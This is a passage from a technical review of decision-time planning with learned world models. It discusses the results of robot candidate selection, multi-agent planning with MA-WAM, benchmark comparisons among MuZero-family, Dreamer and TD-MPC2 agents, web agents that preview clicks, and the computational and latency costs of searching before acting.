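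One experiment sampled 16 candidate sequences at each of a set of decision points and ran them all in the simulator. This gave the success rates of a random choice and of an oracle that knows the real outcomes. The experiment compared both with the success rate of choosing by the system's own learned value estimate.

| Decision points | Number | Random choice | Learned value | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
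| Early in the task | 48 | 68.9% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Throughout the task | 64 | 50.2% | 51.6% | 59.4% |

The 51.6% in the second row is 33 successes out of 64, about one more than a random choice would give. That gain depended partly on how ties were broken. When Yuan and colleagues broke them at random, the learned value's success rate fell to 50.3%, and their uncertainty range for the gain included zero. Two other ways of scoring the predicted images did no better than a random choice.

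A perfect chooser would have gained only about 9 points, because most decisions didn't matter. At 51 of the 64 points, either all 16 candidates succeeded or all of them failed. The available gain is

(1/N) Σ (1 − q)

where N is the number of decision points, q is the share of candidates that succeed, and the sum runs only over points where some succeed and some fail. Among the early decisions there were six such points out of 48, and on average 17.7% of their candidates succeeded. That gives 6/48 × 0.823, or about 10 points, which is the whole gap between the random choice and the oracle. At those six points, the learned value never picked a successful candidate.

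The predicted images for different candidates were also nearly identical, differing by an average of 0.6% per pixel. Yuan and colleagues couldn't determine whether the images don't show what separates success from failure or the scores don't capture it. When the robot used learned value to choose among four candidates at every step of 24 complete tasks, it succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.9% when it used a single sample. The range for that difference was −1.5 to +3.2 points.

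Although a robot that picks an action this way is planning under the strict definition, because a different prediction could have changed its action, it gains almost nothing from doing so.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-WAM*, got much better results with a similar design in simulated tasks where several agents must cooperate. A frozen policy proposes eight joint action sequences, and a separate world model predicts the team's total reward for each. The team carries out the first step of the best sequence, then plans again. Compared with acting directly from the policy, planning improved the average return in 26 of 30 settings, by a mean of 22.0%.

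That mean probably exaggerates the typical gain. Zou and colleagues also reported a gain of 25.6% over picking one of the eight candidates at random. A random pick should do about as well as a single sample, so a few points of difference are probably noise. Percentage gains also become very large when the original score is close to zero, and the results include one large outlier. The count of 26 settings out of 30 is more convincing.

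Over eight steps, the world model in this system ranked candidates well, with an average correlation of 0.81 between its ranking of returns and the real one. The correlation fell to 0.65 over 16 steps, so Zou and colleagues limited planning to at most eight. The gains were largest where the ranking was reliable and the frozen policy had much room to improve. In eight of nine tasks, planning helped more when the policy had learned from worse data. Yuan and colleagues' robot also had some room to improve, but its scores didn't identify the better candidates.

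### Comparing complete agents

Published comparisons of complete systems mostly favour agents that search when they act. In 2023, Hansen, Su and Wang reported that TD-MPC2, which plans a few steps ahead before each action, did better overall on 104 continuous control tasks than DreamerV3, which acts from its trained policy. In 2024, Wang and colleagues reported that EfficientZero V2, a descendant of MuZero, beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks, including Atari games with limited experience. DreamerV3 remains strong on long tasks, and was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations.

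These comparisons don't isolate the effect of planning, because TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 also differ in what their models learn to predict and in how they train their networks. If one system outscores the other, the difference can't be attributed to searching before acting, unlike the last 10 points in Hamrick and colleagues' results. A cleaner comparison would add search to a trained Dreamer agent and remove it from a trained TD-MPC2 agent, keeping everything else the same.

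Language agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks such as shopping on a website, can use a model of their environment for both decision-time and background planning. In 2024, Gu and colleagues introduced WebDreamer, in which a language model predicts the results of several possible clicks before the agent chooses one. It did better than an agent that acted directly, but slightly worse than a search that tried the clicks on the real site. In 2025, Fang and colleagues introduced WebEvolver, which uses a learned model of websites to generate practice sessions for training the agent and can also use it to preview the results of clicks at test time. They reported a gain of about 10% over earlier agents that train on their own experience, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of previews.

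Mistakes in the model affect background planning and decision-time planning differently. If a simulated website accepts a form that the real one would reject, an agent trained on it may learn to leave out a required field every time. An agent that only uses the model to preview actions makes the mistake when it consults the model, and stops making it once someone corrects the model. Simulating a click first may also keep an agent from placing an unwanted order on a live website, a benefit that success rates don't measure.

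### The price of searching

With 50 simulations per move, MuZero runs its dynamics function about 50 times before acting, whereas its stored policy needs a single pass through the encoder and prediction function. On the median task, this search adds about 10 points. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that where search adds so little, it may be sensible to skip it at test time and use the computation for further training on experience the agent already has. Search during training also takes a lot of computation, but it is done only once and the policy keeps the benefit.

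Zou and colleagues report that generating eight candidates and scoring them with their world model takes 473.7 milliseconds. Scoring takes only 12.1 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, or 2.5% of the total. The rest is spent generating the candidates one after another, at about 58 milliseconds each. An agent that acts directly needs only one candidate, so planning takes roughly eight times as long and allows about two decisions per second. In separate measurements, generating the candidates together cut the generation time by a factor of four to six, which would bring the total down to roughly 0.1 seconds.

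Simulated benchmarks usually wait for the agent to act, so time spent planning doesn't lower the scores. A real robot would act on an observation that was already out of date. A 22% gain in simulation could shrink or disappear when the robot has to respond to a moving object, such as a ball rolling off a table. In Go, the board stays the same while the player thinks, and Go was one of the two tasks in which MuZero gained most from searching at test time.

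An agent doesn't have to search before every action. In Yuan and colleagues' second test, ranking the candidates could have changed the outcome at only 13 of 64 decision points, so a robot that knew which ones could have skipped about 80% of its searches without doing worse. Identifying those points is difficult, though, and the researchers did it by running every candidate to the end. Gao and colleagues' planner makes a similar but cruder choice. Before it starts, it checks whether the network that scores sequences rates the retrieved actions clearly better than random ones. If not, the planner ignores the stored guidance and relies on search alone.
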